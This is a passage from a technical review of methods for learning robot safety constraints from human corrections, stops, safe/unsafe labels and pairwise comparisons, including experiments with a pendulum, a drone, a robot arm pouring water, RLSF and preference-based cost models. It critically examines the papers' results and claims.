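### A pendulum and a two-link arm

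In the simplest test, a motor has to bring a pendulum upright. The angle $\alpha$ is zero when the pendulum hangs straight down and $\pi$ when it is upright, and $\dot\alpha$ is the speed at which it swings. The hidden constraint was

$$0.6\,\alpha + \dot\alpha < 3,$$

so the pendulum may swing at up to 3 radians per second at the bottom but only about 1.1 at the top. The learner knew the form of this limit and the 3 on the right. It had to find the two weights, 0.6 and 1.

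The scripted corrections were easier to learn from than a person's would be. Once the safety margin fell below 0.25, the script gave a correction with probability 0.3 at each step, always in the right direction. Whenever the pendulum broke the limit or came near its target, the simulator restarted it at a random angle and speed, so the pendulum approached the limit at many angles. A constraint that was right at one angle but wrong at another would soon have led to another correction.

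Each weight could initially be anywhere from −6 to 2. One run took 14 corrections to come within 0.02 of the true weights, and in a set of ten runs, all did so within 17. The published limit is about 15.6 corrections when calculated correctly, not 17.28, so a run that needed all 17 would have exceeded it. That run would still have been within the repaired bound of 31.

The two-link arm had a more complicated constraint to learn. It swings in a horizontal plane past obstacles that leave only a narrow corridor, and five weights on smooth functions of the hand's position describe where the hand may go. The arm needed 25 to 30 corrections, and the map of its learned safe region looked almost identical to the true one. The tolerance was looser than for the pendulum, at about 11% of the length of the true weight vector compared with less than 2%. The team built the true constraint from the same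 five functions that the learner used, so a correct setting of the weights was certain to exist.

To test misspecification, Xie and colleagues restricted both pendulum weights to a box from −1 to 0.8. The true weight on speed was 1, so the true limit was stricter about speed than the box allowed. The guesses moved to the edge of the box, as the theorem predicts, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections. The script always corrected the pendulum in time, so this experiment did not cover cases like the strict diner, whose corrections all came too late.

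### Other ways to learn from the same corrections

The team found few existing methods to compare with and adapted two. One, gradient matching, treats the size and direction of each correction as an exact measurement of how the person would change the controls. Over 50 pendulum runs, gradient matching needed an average of 240.38 corrections to reach the required accuracy, while hypothesis space cutting needed 11.76.

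Much of that gap may come from the step size. The team trained gradient matching with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.02. Adam usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. If gradient matching started from the same guess as the cutting method, −2 for both weights, the weight on speed had to move by 3, which takes about 150 updates however informative the corrections are. The best run took just over 160. A larger step, or several updates per correction, might have narrowed the gap considerably.

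The other baseline adapts a method from *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023), which infers a constraint from the moments when a supervisor stops the robot. The adapted version uses only where the person stepped in and ignores which way she pushed. It models the probability of an intervention as $e^{g_\theta(\xi)}$, which is 1 at the limit, 0.90 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.41 at a margin of 0.9. The learner can make the recorded interventions more probable by moving its limit towards the places where they happened. If a cautious supervisor steps in early, the learned limit ends up in the wrong place.

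That happened when the script started correcting far from the boundary. The cutting method found the right weights at every distance the team tried, from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the cutting method could use the direction of the corrections, so the result is better evidence that knowing the direction helps than that learning from stops is flawed.

Xie and colleagues also replaced the centre of the ellipsoid with a guess drawn at random from the hypothesis space. The average number of corrections rose only from 11.76 to 11.88, but the standard deviation rose from 2.14 to 3.50 and the computation took about 25% longer. With two weights, using the centre makes the number of corrections more predictable but barely reduces it. Using the centre may matter more with the 20 weights that the robots had to learn from people.

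### Fifteen people and two games

The 15 participants, 13 men and 2 women, were all students at Arizona State University and new to the study. After two practice rounds, each played ten trials of two simulation games, using the keyboard to correct the robot.

In the drone game, the drone had to fly through a narrow gate to reach a target. The controller had the gate's approximate distance but not its size or position. Its constraint was a weighted sum of 20 smooth bumps at that distance, ten spread out horizontally and ten vertically. A trial succeeded if the drone flew through the gate without a collision and reached its target six times in a row. It failed if the participant needed more than 25 corrections or gave up.

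The other game used a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, which had to pass its gripper through a narrow slot at the right height and tilt. A trial succeeded if the gripper reached the targets without touching the slot. Collisions between the slot and the rest of the arm did not count as failures.

| Experiment | Trials | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
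| Drone through a gate | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Real arm pouring water | 75 | 84.0% | 6.88 ± 3.26 |

These are good results for beginners. Each update took about 0.15 seconds, so the drone could respond to a correction mid-flight and learn its constraint within a few flights. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to wrong corrections.

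The spread in the drone game is strange, however, because a standard deviation of 10.6 is close to the largest possible with an average of 15.7 corrections and a maximum of 25. Unless the limit was not strict, most successful trials must have taken either very few corrections or nearly the full 25. The paper suggests that the drone's longer flights let people vary more in where and when they corrected it.

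Unlike Jin and colleagues, the team tested only one method with the participants, so the success rates show that people can teach a constraint this way but not that it works better than other methods.

### Pouring water with a real arm

The same 15 people then taught a real Franka arm to pour water while moving. The arm carried a watering pot from one side of a small sink to the other and had to pour more than 50 grams into the sink on the way. The program did not have the sink's exact size or position. To correct the arm, a participant took hold of it, at which point it went limp, and moved it. The program used the gripper's displacement as the direction of the correction.

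Each person had five trials, with at most 15 corrections in each. The nozzle stayed sealed during teaching, so participants had to imagine where the water would go. When a participant was satisfied with the motion, the team opened the nozzle, ran the arm again and weighed the water. In one trial, the arm began to tilt the pot after two corrections but would have spilled the water. After three corrections it could pour into the sink, though the participant disliked the height and angle. She was satisfied after five.

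The success criterion was pouring more than 50 grams of water, regardless of spills. Xie and colleagues motivate the task with corrosive or toxic liquids, for which a spill would be the main danger, but the only check on spilling was the participants' own judgement.

The learned constraint also specified part of the task. The objective rewarded only moving the pot to the far side, and the arm poured because of the constraint, which was defined on the gripper's height and tilt near the sink. This is a legitimate use of the method, but it means the 84% success rate measures how well people taught the arm to pour as much as how well they taught it to be safe.

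Xie and colleagues attribute the slightly lower success rate to noisy signals, timing delays and the caution of people who had never handled a robot. They think the arm needed fewer corrections because the task left more freedom and people could see a real arm better than one on a screen. Practice may have helped too, since all the participants had played the games.

### The half-learned gate

For the drone game, Xie and colleagues averaged the learned weights and drew the resulting safety boundary over the real gate. The boundary resembled the gate's top edge but was missing the bottom edge.

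The reason is that all three targets were at a height of 9, above the gate. The drone was always climbing when it reached the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, usually by pushing it down. It rarely came close enough to the bottom edge for anyone to correct it there.

Suppose the gate's opening runs from a height of 4 to 6. If every target pulls the drone upwards, the limits "no higher than 6" and "between 4 and 6" can produce identical flights. The participants could see the whole gate and presumably wanted the drone to avoid all of it. But once the drone had learned the upper limit, they had nothing left to correct, so the algorithm could not distinguish the two constraints.

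So the drone could succeed without learning the constraint its teachers had in mind. Each of its six clean flights in a row went to one of the same three high targets, so more flights of this kind would not have revealed the missing edge. A single target below the gate probably would have, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if it is given one.

A constraint should carry over to new tasks, but the learned boundary partly reflected where the drone had been. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend training on more varied targets so that people can correct the robot along the whole boundary. The random restarts did this for the pendulum. With a real robot, someone has to know which tasks will take it to parts of the boundary it hasn't reached, which is hard when nobody can write the boundary down.

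### Learning from stops

The abstract by Xie and colleagues describes their method as, to their knowledge, the first to learn safety constraints from human feedback. Poletti and colleagues had published theirs the year before. They model the probability that a supervisor stops the robot in state $s$, while it follows policy $\pi$, as

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi) = 1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\Big).$$

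The sum is the cost the supervisor expects from this point on. $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how cautious she is, and larger values make her stop the robot earlier. With $\alpha = 1$, she stops it with probability 0.10 if the expected cost is 0.1, 0.63 if it is 1, and 0.95 if it is 3. The learner fits a cost function $c$ that explains both the stops and the runs that nobody stopped.

Poletti and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with an agent that had to reach a goal among five fixed hazards. A simulated supervisor interacted with the agent 100 times and gave ten pieces of feedback each time. Afterwards, the agent earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback and committed fewer violations. However, the method subtracts the learned cost from the reward, so it penalizes violations but doesn't set a strict limit on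 them.

One hundred volunteers watched nine videos of the agent and indicated whether and when they would have stopped it, but people did not train the agent. For three of the four videos that the paper plots, the formula with a suitable $\gamma$ gave a stopping time close to the volunteers' median. This is encouraging, though being able to try several values of $\gamma$ on each video makes it easier to match people's timing.

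Other precedents include *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback*, which Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein presented at a robotics conference in October 2023, and *Learning from Interventions* (2020), by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues. Spencer and colleagues argued that a robot can learn both when an expert intervenes and when she lets it carry on. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes their approach as treating the motion before an intervention as a violated constraint.

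The broad claim to be first is therefore wrong. In their conclusion, Xie and colleagues claim only to have the first "certifiable" method for learning safety constraints online from human feedback, meaning one that guarantees a limit on the number of corrections. That claim is easier to defend, even if the published limit sometimes needs fixing. They also had people teach the constraint from start to finish, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, which Poletti and colleagues did not.

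### When feedback covers only part of the danger

Later work on stops measured a problem much like the half-learned gate. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated quadcopter flights and stops any that become unsafe. The program records the state at each stop and treats new states as suspect if they are close enough to a recorded one.

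To decide how close to a recorded stop should trigger a warning, the method measures the distance from each stop to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 10%, it uses the 24th smallest of these distances as the cutoff. On average, the warning system will miss at most 10% of the situations in which the person would have stopped the flight. A refined version also uses the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the unsafe region, but only if future flights resemble the ones the person watched.

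Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when test flights differ from the training flights. They placed obstacles on both sides of a simulated room and used collisions in place of human stops. When the training flights included collisions on both sides, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5% wherever the test flights started. When all the training collisions came from one side, the miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started on the other side. The drone's missing edge has the same cause. Its targets were high, so people seldom corrected it near the bottom of the gate.

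A robot that follows a learned constraint can encounter new hazards that the constraint does not cover. The original controller crashed in 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues made it avoid the suspect region, it still crashed in 32%, mostly at obstacle corners outside the region. The region could not have covered these crashes because the drone took those routes only to avoid it. A backup controller that steered towards previously recorded safe flights reduced the crash rate to 14%.

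Online corrections have an advantage here. The person in the drone game watched the robot fly under its latest constraint, so she could object if a correction sent it into a new danger, but only in the tasks she watched.

### From constraints to policies

Most newer research on interventions trains the robot's policy directly without trying to extract a separate constraint. Bıyık describes MILE, a method that assumes a person intervenes when she expects her action to be better than the robot's by more than the effort of intervening. If she could have intervened and didn't, MILE treats that as mild approval. Hypothesis space cutting does not use the absence of interventions. This information would not have helped with the bottom of the gate anyway, because the drone rarely went there.

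*OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that shape each policy update in robot manipulation. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzes real corrections and finds them suboptimal and sometimes at odds with what the robot was learning. Its algorithm relies on corrections less as they become rarer and returns to the original task reward. That is sensible if the aim is to do the task well, but it would be a poor way to treat a safety limit, since people may stop intervening because the robot has learned to respect the limit.

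The laboratory behind the drone experiments has also moved towards learning rewards. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use pairwise preferences instead of corrections and allow the reward to be a neural network. Their method also tolerates some mistakes in each batch of answers, which the original method could not.

Comparisons can also supply information that corrections don't. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A correction only compares trajectories with the same starting point, and an emergency stop only compares a trajectory with its own beginning, so both rule out fewer rewards than a full set of comparisons would. The proof does not cover constraints, but a similar problem arises with the gate. A person can judge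 a recorded flight near the bottom edge at any time, but can correct the drone there only if some target makes it fly that low.

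## Learning a cost function from safe and unsafe labels

If someone labels a recorded run of 500 steps unsafe, the label doesn't show which states made it unsafe. Identifying those states is the main problem for Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which Chirra and colleagues published in 2024. Later methods that learn from labels or comparisons often use RLSF as a baseline.

RLSF alternates between two stages. In the first, the current policy acts in a simulator, and an evaluator labels segments of some of the runs. In the second, the program fits a cost function to the stored labels and improves the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the learned cost in place of the true one. The learned cost is either 0 or 1 for each pair of state and action (called a "state" here for short), and the designer supplies the threshold.

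### Why the exact likelihood breaks down

A segment is safe only if every state in it is safe. If $p(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimated probability that a state is safe, the probability that the evaluator calls the segment from step $i$ to step $j$ safe is

$$p(\tau_{i:j}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t,a_t).$$

The textbook approach is to choose the estimates that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y=1$ for a safe label and $y=0$ for an unsafe one, this means minimising the average of

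$$-\,y\,\log p(\tau_{i:j}) \;-\; (1-y)\,\log\big(1-p(\tau_{i:j})\big).$$

This works for short segments. Over 500 steps, however, an untrained network that gives every state a 0.5 probability of being safe produces a product of about $3\times10^{-151}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss for an unsafe label is then also zero because the 0.5 probabilities together already account for the label, so the network learns nothing about which state was at fault. If the network instead gives every state in an unsafe segment a probability close to 1, the logarithm's argument approaches zero and the gradient becomes enormous. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on this loss with one label per run, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

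### Giving every state its segment's label

RLSF replaces $1-\prod p$, the probability that at least one state is unsafe, with $\prod(1-p)$, the probability that all of them are. The loss for a segment becomes a sum over its states:

$$-\sum_{t=i}^{j}\Big[\,y\,\log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\,\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The program can now break up the segments, give each state its segment's label and train an ordinary classifier. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the states labeled safe are all safe, but many of the states labeled unsafe are safe too.

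Chirra and colleagues prove that this surrogate loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose only the third state in an unsafe segment is actually unsafe, and the network gives the three states probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of being safe. The exact loss is 0.08, which indicates an excellent fit, but the surrogate loss is 4.7. On this segment alone, minimizing the surrogate loss pushes the network to label all three states unsafe. The network can learn that the first two are harmless only if they also appear in other segments that the evaluator calls safe.

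How often they have to turn up follows from a short calculation. Let a state occur $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones. Its share of the loss is $-d_g\log p - d_b\log(1-p)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{d_g}{p}+\frac{d_b}{1-p}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = \frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}.$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when $p^*$ is below one half, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose a car passes the same stretch of empty road on ten runs. Nothing goes wrong on four of them, and on the other six the car later cuts in ahead of a lorry. For the empty stretch, $p^*$ is $4/10 = 0.4$, so RLSF marks it as unsafe although nothing dangerous happened there. The moment of cutting in occurs only in unsafe segments, so its $p^*$ is 0.

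### Why the errors run towards caution

With correct labels, RLSF can classify a safe state as unsafe but not the reverse. Chirra and colleagues show that any policy's learned cost exceeds its true cost by exactly the expected discounted number of visits to safe states with $d_b > d_g$. Since this number cannot be negative, a policy whose learned cost is under the threshold also has a true cost under it.

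The guarantee requires error-free labels. The majority vote tolerates some mistakes, but if the evaluator overlooks the same unsafe state in six segments out of ten, the state scores 0.6 and RLSF treats it as safe. Every state also has to occur in the labelled data, because otherwise the formula is zero divided by zero. In practice, a neural network estimates the cost of a missing state from similar ones, and nothing ensures that the estimate errs toward unsafe. Finally, someone has to know the right threshold, and training has to produce a policy that meets it.

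RLSF's caution depends heavily on segment length. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. In segments of 70 steps or more, a safe state will more often than not share its segment with an unsafe one, so RLSF would mark every state as unsafe. Real violations tend to cluster, which leaves more segments without any unsafe states, but only labels on single states are certain to remove the error.

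Chirra and colleagues also expect the error to shrink as data accumulate. More data in the same proportions would not help, since 400 safe and 600 unsafe occurrences still give 0.4, but a better policy can change the proportions. If the car passes the empty stretch five more times without incident, the score rises to $9/15 = 0.6$ and the false alarm disappears. However, a policy that avoids the stretch because of its false cost will never collect those five runs, whereas a state with too low a cost attracts the policy and may lead to new labels. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop, together with forgetting, explains why agents that kept only about the last two rounds of labels became overly cautious.

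They also tried compensating for the bias by raising the threshold. In Car Circle, a task with a relatively large bias, bigger increases gave better performance. But the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, which nobody can measure without the true cost.

### Choosing which runs to label

Labelling every run would take too long, so RLSF shows the evaluator only novel runs. It multiplies each state's measurements by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which form the state's code. States with similar proportions between their measurements get the same code. A state is novel if its code has not yet appeared in the labelled data, and a run is novel if it has at least $e$ novel states. (The published pseudocode reverses the inequality and would select familiar states.) As the policy changes less, fewer runs qualify, so the number of queries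 falls without a schedule.

In one test, this rule generated about 1,950 queries. Chirra and colleagues compared it with alternatives that used 2,000 queries each. These chose queries either at random or by how unsure the network was, and either spread them evenly across the rounds or made most of them early. The novelty rule gave the best results. The network was also less accurate on novel runs than on familiar ones, which supports the idea behind the rule.

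But RLSF can misclassify a familiar state. The empty stretch of road counts as familiar after its first labelled run, even while RLSF wrongly classifies it as unsafe. The novelty rule is not designed to collect the labels that would correct this error.

### The benchmark results

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks. Seven limited the robot's position or speed and allowed no violations. The other four, the Goal and Push tasks, contained obstacles and allowed an average cost of 35 or 40 per episode. A script generated every label from the true cost.

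In 7 of the 11 tasks, RLSF's average return came to within roughly 80% of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. This is a demanding comparison, since it sets an average over six runs against a single best one. RLSF also did better than two methods that imitate good runs and avoid bad ones, although those methods received a label for every run. Some of the results were:

| Task | Each label covers | Runs labelled | Average return (best known-cost run) | Safety under RLSF |
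|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 steps | 890 | 36.4 (45.3) | 1.9% of steps unsafe |
| Car Circle | 500 steps | 1,063 | 9.4 (14.3) | 0.54% of steps unsafe |
| Walker2d | 1,000 steps | 4,170 | 2,783 (2,947) | 0.05% of steps unsafe |
| Point Goal | 1 step | 7,892 | 24.7 (26.2) | cost 35.1, threshold 40 |
| Car Goal | 1 step | 3,867 | 24.3 (27.4) | cost 41.3, threshold 40 |
| Point Push | 1 step | 6,409 | 2.7 (6.0) | cost 30.5, threshold 35 |

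The Walker2d result is impressive for about four thousand yes-or-no answers. On Car Goal, the cost went slightly over the threshold, as it did for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. Returns were weakest on the two Push tasks, at about half the reference. Overestimation is unlikely to be the reason, because labels on single states identify exactly which states are unsafe.

The Goal and Push tasks used a label for each state because their obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly. With longer segments in Point Goal, the learned cost was much too high and performance dropped sharply. Li and colleagues also suspect that overestimated costs caused RLSF's low returns in their later comparison.

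Labeling single states takes a lot of an evaluator's time. Point Goal needed 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million labels, which would take three months of nonstop work at one label per second. The abstract's claim of near-optimal performance from trajectory-level feedback alone holds for some of the position and speed tasks but not for the tasks with obstacles.

### The same cost function in another body

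A learned cost function should work for a different robot if it describes the danger rather than the robot. Chirra and colleagues learned one with Point, a simple robot, and used it unchanged to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control. They excluded the robot's speed and acceleration from the function's inputs and used only readings from the sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles.

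In the Circle task, Doggo earned a return of 2.00 and violated the limit on 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. In the Goal task, it earned a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3 with the transferred cost, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 with the true cost, against a threshold of 40. The transferred cost clearly remained useful, though these are averages over only three runs.

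However, the new robot had the same task and the same kinds of obstacle, so the experiment doesn't test Ray and colleagues' conjecture that prohibitions carry over to new tasks. The designers also had to know which sensors mattered for safety. If the constraint had been a limit on the robot's own speed, leaving out the speed measurement would have removed the constraint.

### Three driving scenarios

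For driving, Chirra and colleagues used Driver, a simple simulator that treats cars as points with a position, heading and speed. The learner steers and accelerates, while the other cars follow fixed paths with some random variation. Two of the scenarios, a blocked road and a lane change, came with the simulator. The team added a third, in which the car has to use the oncoming lane to overtake a slower car.

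The reward favours fast progress and already includes penalties for collisions, leaving the road and driving backwards. Plain PPO trained on this reward still drove unsafely. The separate true cost adds limits on speed and on the distance to other cars. RLSF's violation rate was far below plain PPO's and similar to that of PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true cost.

These experiments also used single-state labels, this time because the untrained car drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe. The blocked-road experiment alone needed about 6,240 runs of up to 100 steps, or more than 600,000 labels if every run lasted all 100 steps.

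A script gave these labels too, and its idea of a safe distance was crude. It called the car too close whenever

$$e^{-30\,(10\,d_x^2+2\,d_y^2)+0.3} \ge 0.4,$$

where $d_x$ is the sideways distance to the other car and $d_y$ the distance along the road. This describes an oval a little over twice as long as it is wide. Its size doesn't depend on speed, so the script accepts the same gap behind a slow car and a fast one. RLSF may have learned this rule well, but it isn't how most people judge following distance.

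Chirra and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that some tasks needed labels on single states and that none of the labels came from people. They call for experiments with people, whose labels would be noisier.

### Keeping the product

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) returns to the problem of assigning blame to individual steps, using the product that RLSF had abandoned. Its network processes a run in order and estimates, after each step, the probability that the run is still acceptable. Each step multiplies this probability by a factor between 0 and 1, and the step's cost is minus the factor's logarithm. If a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, it costs 1.1. If the next step leaves the probability at 0.3, that step costs nothing, even though the evaluator rejected the run. To keep the calculation stable, the program adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the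 factors, and it doesn't let any logarithm fall below −7.

TraCeS does not require the threshold as an input. The designer chooses the share of runs that should be acceptable, usually 90%, and the labels define "acceptable". In 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 unsafe steps, the average cost stayed within the limit in every task. The learned costs usually peaked near the step where a run crossed the limit.

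Most of these labels came at regular checkpoints within a run, often every 20 steps. With only one label at the end of a run, the cost went over the limit in two of the four tasks the team tried, averaging 51 in one of them. It is still hard to work out from a single label which steps were unsafe.

Low and colleagues also ran RLSF on eight of their tasks, with mixed results. In one circle task its average cost was only 1.6 out of a permitted 25, while in another it was 33.8 and varied greatly between runs. The labels did not follow the rule RLSF assumes. A run with ten unsafe steps was still acceptable, so runs labelled safe could contain unsafe states, and RLSF's errors were no longer guaranteed to be overcautious. This may explain the high cost, but so could unstable training.

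In a small test with human labels, RLSF succeeded in 50% of runs and TraCeS in 67%. The task was to keep a simulated two-legged runner upright for 150 steps, after training on 100 labelled runs. Each method had 30 test runs, so the difference is 15 successes against 20, which is weak evidence that TraCeS is better.

Low and colleagues describe the learned values as safety substitutes that are useful for control, and the evidence supports this description. They don't claim to recover the true cost.

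### Danger before the violation

If a person stops a run at the first unsafe state, as in the method of Feldman and colleagues, the location of the violation is known, but the mistake that led to it may have come earlier. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) spreads the cost of a stop over the steps before it. The method uses a fixed set of recorded runs, so it cannot get more labels.

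A network predicts from the steps so far whether a run will end in a stop, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predictions after four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the run then ends in a stop. The steps cost 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the third accounts for most of the total. The last step costs 0.2 rather than 0.1 because the method adds whatever is missing to bring the total to 1.

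This reduced violations roughly fivefold in simulated highway driving and a simulated arm task. The accompanying theorem shows that spreading the cost doesn't change which policy is best. The theorem depends only on the total cost, so it holds no matter how poor the predictions are and isn't evidence that the method assigns cost to the right step. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds situations that tend to precede violations, not necessarily the actions that cause them.

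RLSF's labelling rule is an instance of multiple instance learning, in which a bag of items counts as positive if at least one item is positive, and only the bag's label is given. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) applies the idea to bags of whole trajectories. It starts with a few trajectories known to be bad, such as recorded accidents, and a large unlabelled collection that mixes good and bad. It learns a cost that is higher for bags of bad trajectories than for bags from the unlabelled collection, then trains a policy to imitate the lower-cost trajectories. Nobody has to label a trajectory as safe, but the argument for the method assumes that the bad trajectories are about equally bad.

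*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from comparisons of which of two segments is safer, and uses yes-or-no labels on whole runs only for calibration. The benchmark's cost function still supplies both the comparisons and the labels, so that labelling errors don't obscure how well the algorithm works.

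## How pairwise comparisons become a cost function

Comparisons can rank a robot's trajectories from safest to most dangerous, but they don't show where in the ranking the safety limit falls. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(C(\tau_2)-C(\tau_1))$, where $C(\tau)$ is the cost of trajectory $\tau$ and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, so a constant added to every trajectory's cost cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about rewards, describing a model trained on comparisons as a proxy, not "an absolute measurement device".

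Adding a constant to every policy's total reward doesn't change which policy is best, but adding 10 to every policy's total cost has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 10. A tiny error can cause such a shift because the learned cost function scores each step separately and the errors add up. In runs of 1,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.01 per step adds about 1 to every total, and comparing runs of that length wouldn't reveal it.

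Asking people how strongly they prefer one run to another doesn't remove the constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns from the strength of preferences and still determines scores only up to an added constant. If people never compare motorway drives with town drives, each group has its own unknown constant.

Comparisons of complete runs also leave some doubt about which steps are dangerous. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what even unlimited data cannot determine. For example, a cost function could add one unit when a car enters a narrow street and subtract it when the car leaves. Without discounting, this would not change the total cost of any run that starts and ends outside the street. Comparing fragments of any length, including empty ones, would settle both questions because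 an empty fragment always has zero cost, but nobody can sensibly judge whether a drive is safer than no drive.

### Setting the threshold with labels

Safety labels are a more practical way to fix the zero point. In PbCRL, short for Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning, Li and colleagues compare each labelled trajectory with an imagined one exactly at the limit, $\tau_{\text{th}}$, whose learned cost they set to zero. Writing $\hat C$ for the learned cost of a trajectory, they get

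$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_{\text{th}})-\hat C(\tau)\big)=\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big).$$

A trajectory with a learned cost of −1 has a 0.73 probability of being safe, and one with a learned cost of 2 has a 0.12 probability. Nobody has to describe the imagined trajectory, because the formula uses only its cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea to learn from crowdworkers' judgements of whether a language model's answers were harmful.

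Comparisons can work against the labels. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give an example with two safe items, of which evaluators always judge the second to be slightly worse. Fix the first item's learned cost at $C_1=-0.9$. Each comparison pushes the second item's cost $C_2$ up, and each safe label pushes it down. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the two balance when

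$$N\,\sigma(C_1-C_2)=K\,\sigma(C_2).$$

With twice as many comparisons as labels, $C_2$ settles at about 0.1, so the model classifies the second item as unsafe despite its label. Pandit and colleagues conclude that cost models should learn from labels alone.

The problem should be milder in PbCRL, where every comparison comes with a label for both trajectories. If labels and comparisons have equal weight, then $N=K$ and $C_2$ settles at −0.45, on the safe side. The example also leaves out comparisons with unsafe items, which would lower $C_2$ further.

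### A correct ranking with the wrong average

Once the zero point is set, a well-trained model ranks every trajectory correctly and gives a cost above zero to all the unsafe ones and no others. That would be enough if the limit applied to each trajectory separately. Dai and colleagues began with a limit of this kind but found it hard to guarantee for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. PbCRL also limits the average, which depends on how large the costs are and not only on whether they are above zero.

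Take a policy that produces nine fairly safe runs and one disastrous one:

| | Each of nine runs | The tenth run | Average | Largest acceptable average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 5 | 200 | 24.5 | 20 |
| Learned cost | −1 | 5 | −0.4 | 0 |

The learned costs rank and classify all ten runs correctly, but the policy passes a test it should fail, because the test depends on the average cost. The tenth run's true cost is 180 above the threshold and the others are each 15 below, so the true average is above the threshold. The tenth run is therefore 12 times as far from the threshold as each of the others, but in the learned costs it is only 5 times as far, at 5 above compared with 1 below. This puts the learned average below the threshold. The policy would fail only if the tenth run's learned cost were more than 9 above the threshold.

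Training does little to make that correction because the loss is already close to zero. With learned costs of −1 and 5, the model predicts the right answer with probability $\sigma(6)$, or 99.75%. Raising the tenth run's cost to 12, which would give the correct ratio, would lower the loss on a comparison only from about 0.0025 to 0.000002.

An evaluator's mistakes can help determine how much two runs differ in cost. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if she picks the more dangerous run 27% of the time, the costs differ by 1. If she never makes a mistake, her answers show only which run has the higher cost. Skalse and colleagues therefore find that comparisons with this kind of noise carry more information than perfect ones, provided there are enough comparisons and the noise follows the assumed formula exactly.

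The comparisons in PbCRL's robot and driving experiments came from a simulated labeller that normally made no mistakes. Each answer can be drawn as an arrow from the safer run to the more dangerous one. *ResponseRank* cites a classical result that the answers determine the scores, up to a constant, if every run can be reached from every other by following arrows. Perfect answers don't meet this condition, because no arrow leads back to a safer run. Doubling all the learned costs then always improves the fit, so their final sizes depend on the network and on when training stops.

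People sometimes misjudge which of two runs is safer, but hardly ever when one has a few scrapes and the other is a disaster. A learner would therefore have to estimate how bad the disaster is from many comparisons between runs of intermediate danger. Another option is to ask people to compare whole policies, such as one that leads to disaster in one run out of ten and one that leads to a moderate scrape in every run. Skalse and colleagues prove that consistent preferences between such gambles determine the relative sizes of the differences in total cost between runs. These comparisons are directly about average cost, though they are probably harder to make.

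### When a few runs dominate the average

Li and colleagues argue that safety costs usually have a heavy tail, meaning that a few runs with very high costs account for much of the average. They attribute this to one failure leading to others, which they call a chain reaction in a plain-language summary. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to be in danger on the next step too. "Heavy tail" here just means a long right tail. In the strict sense, a heavy tail falls off more slowly than an exponential curve, which is impossible when a run has a fixed number of steps and a maximum cost per step.

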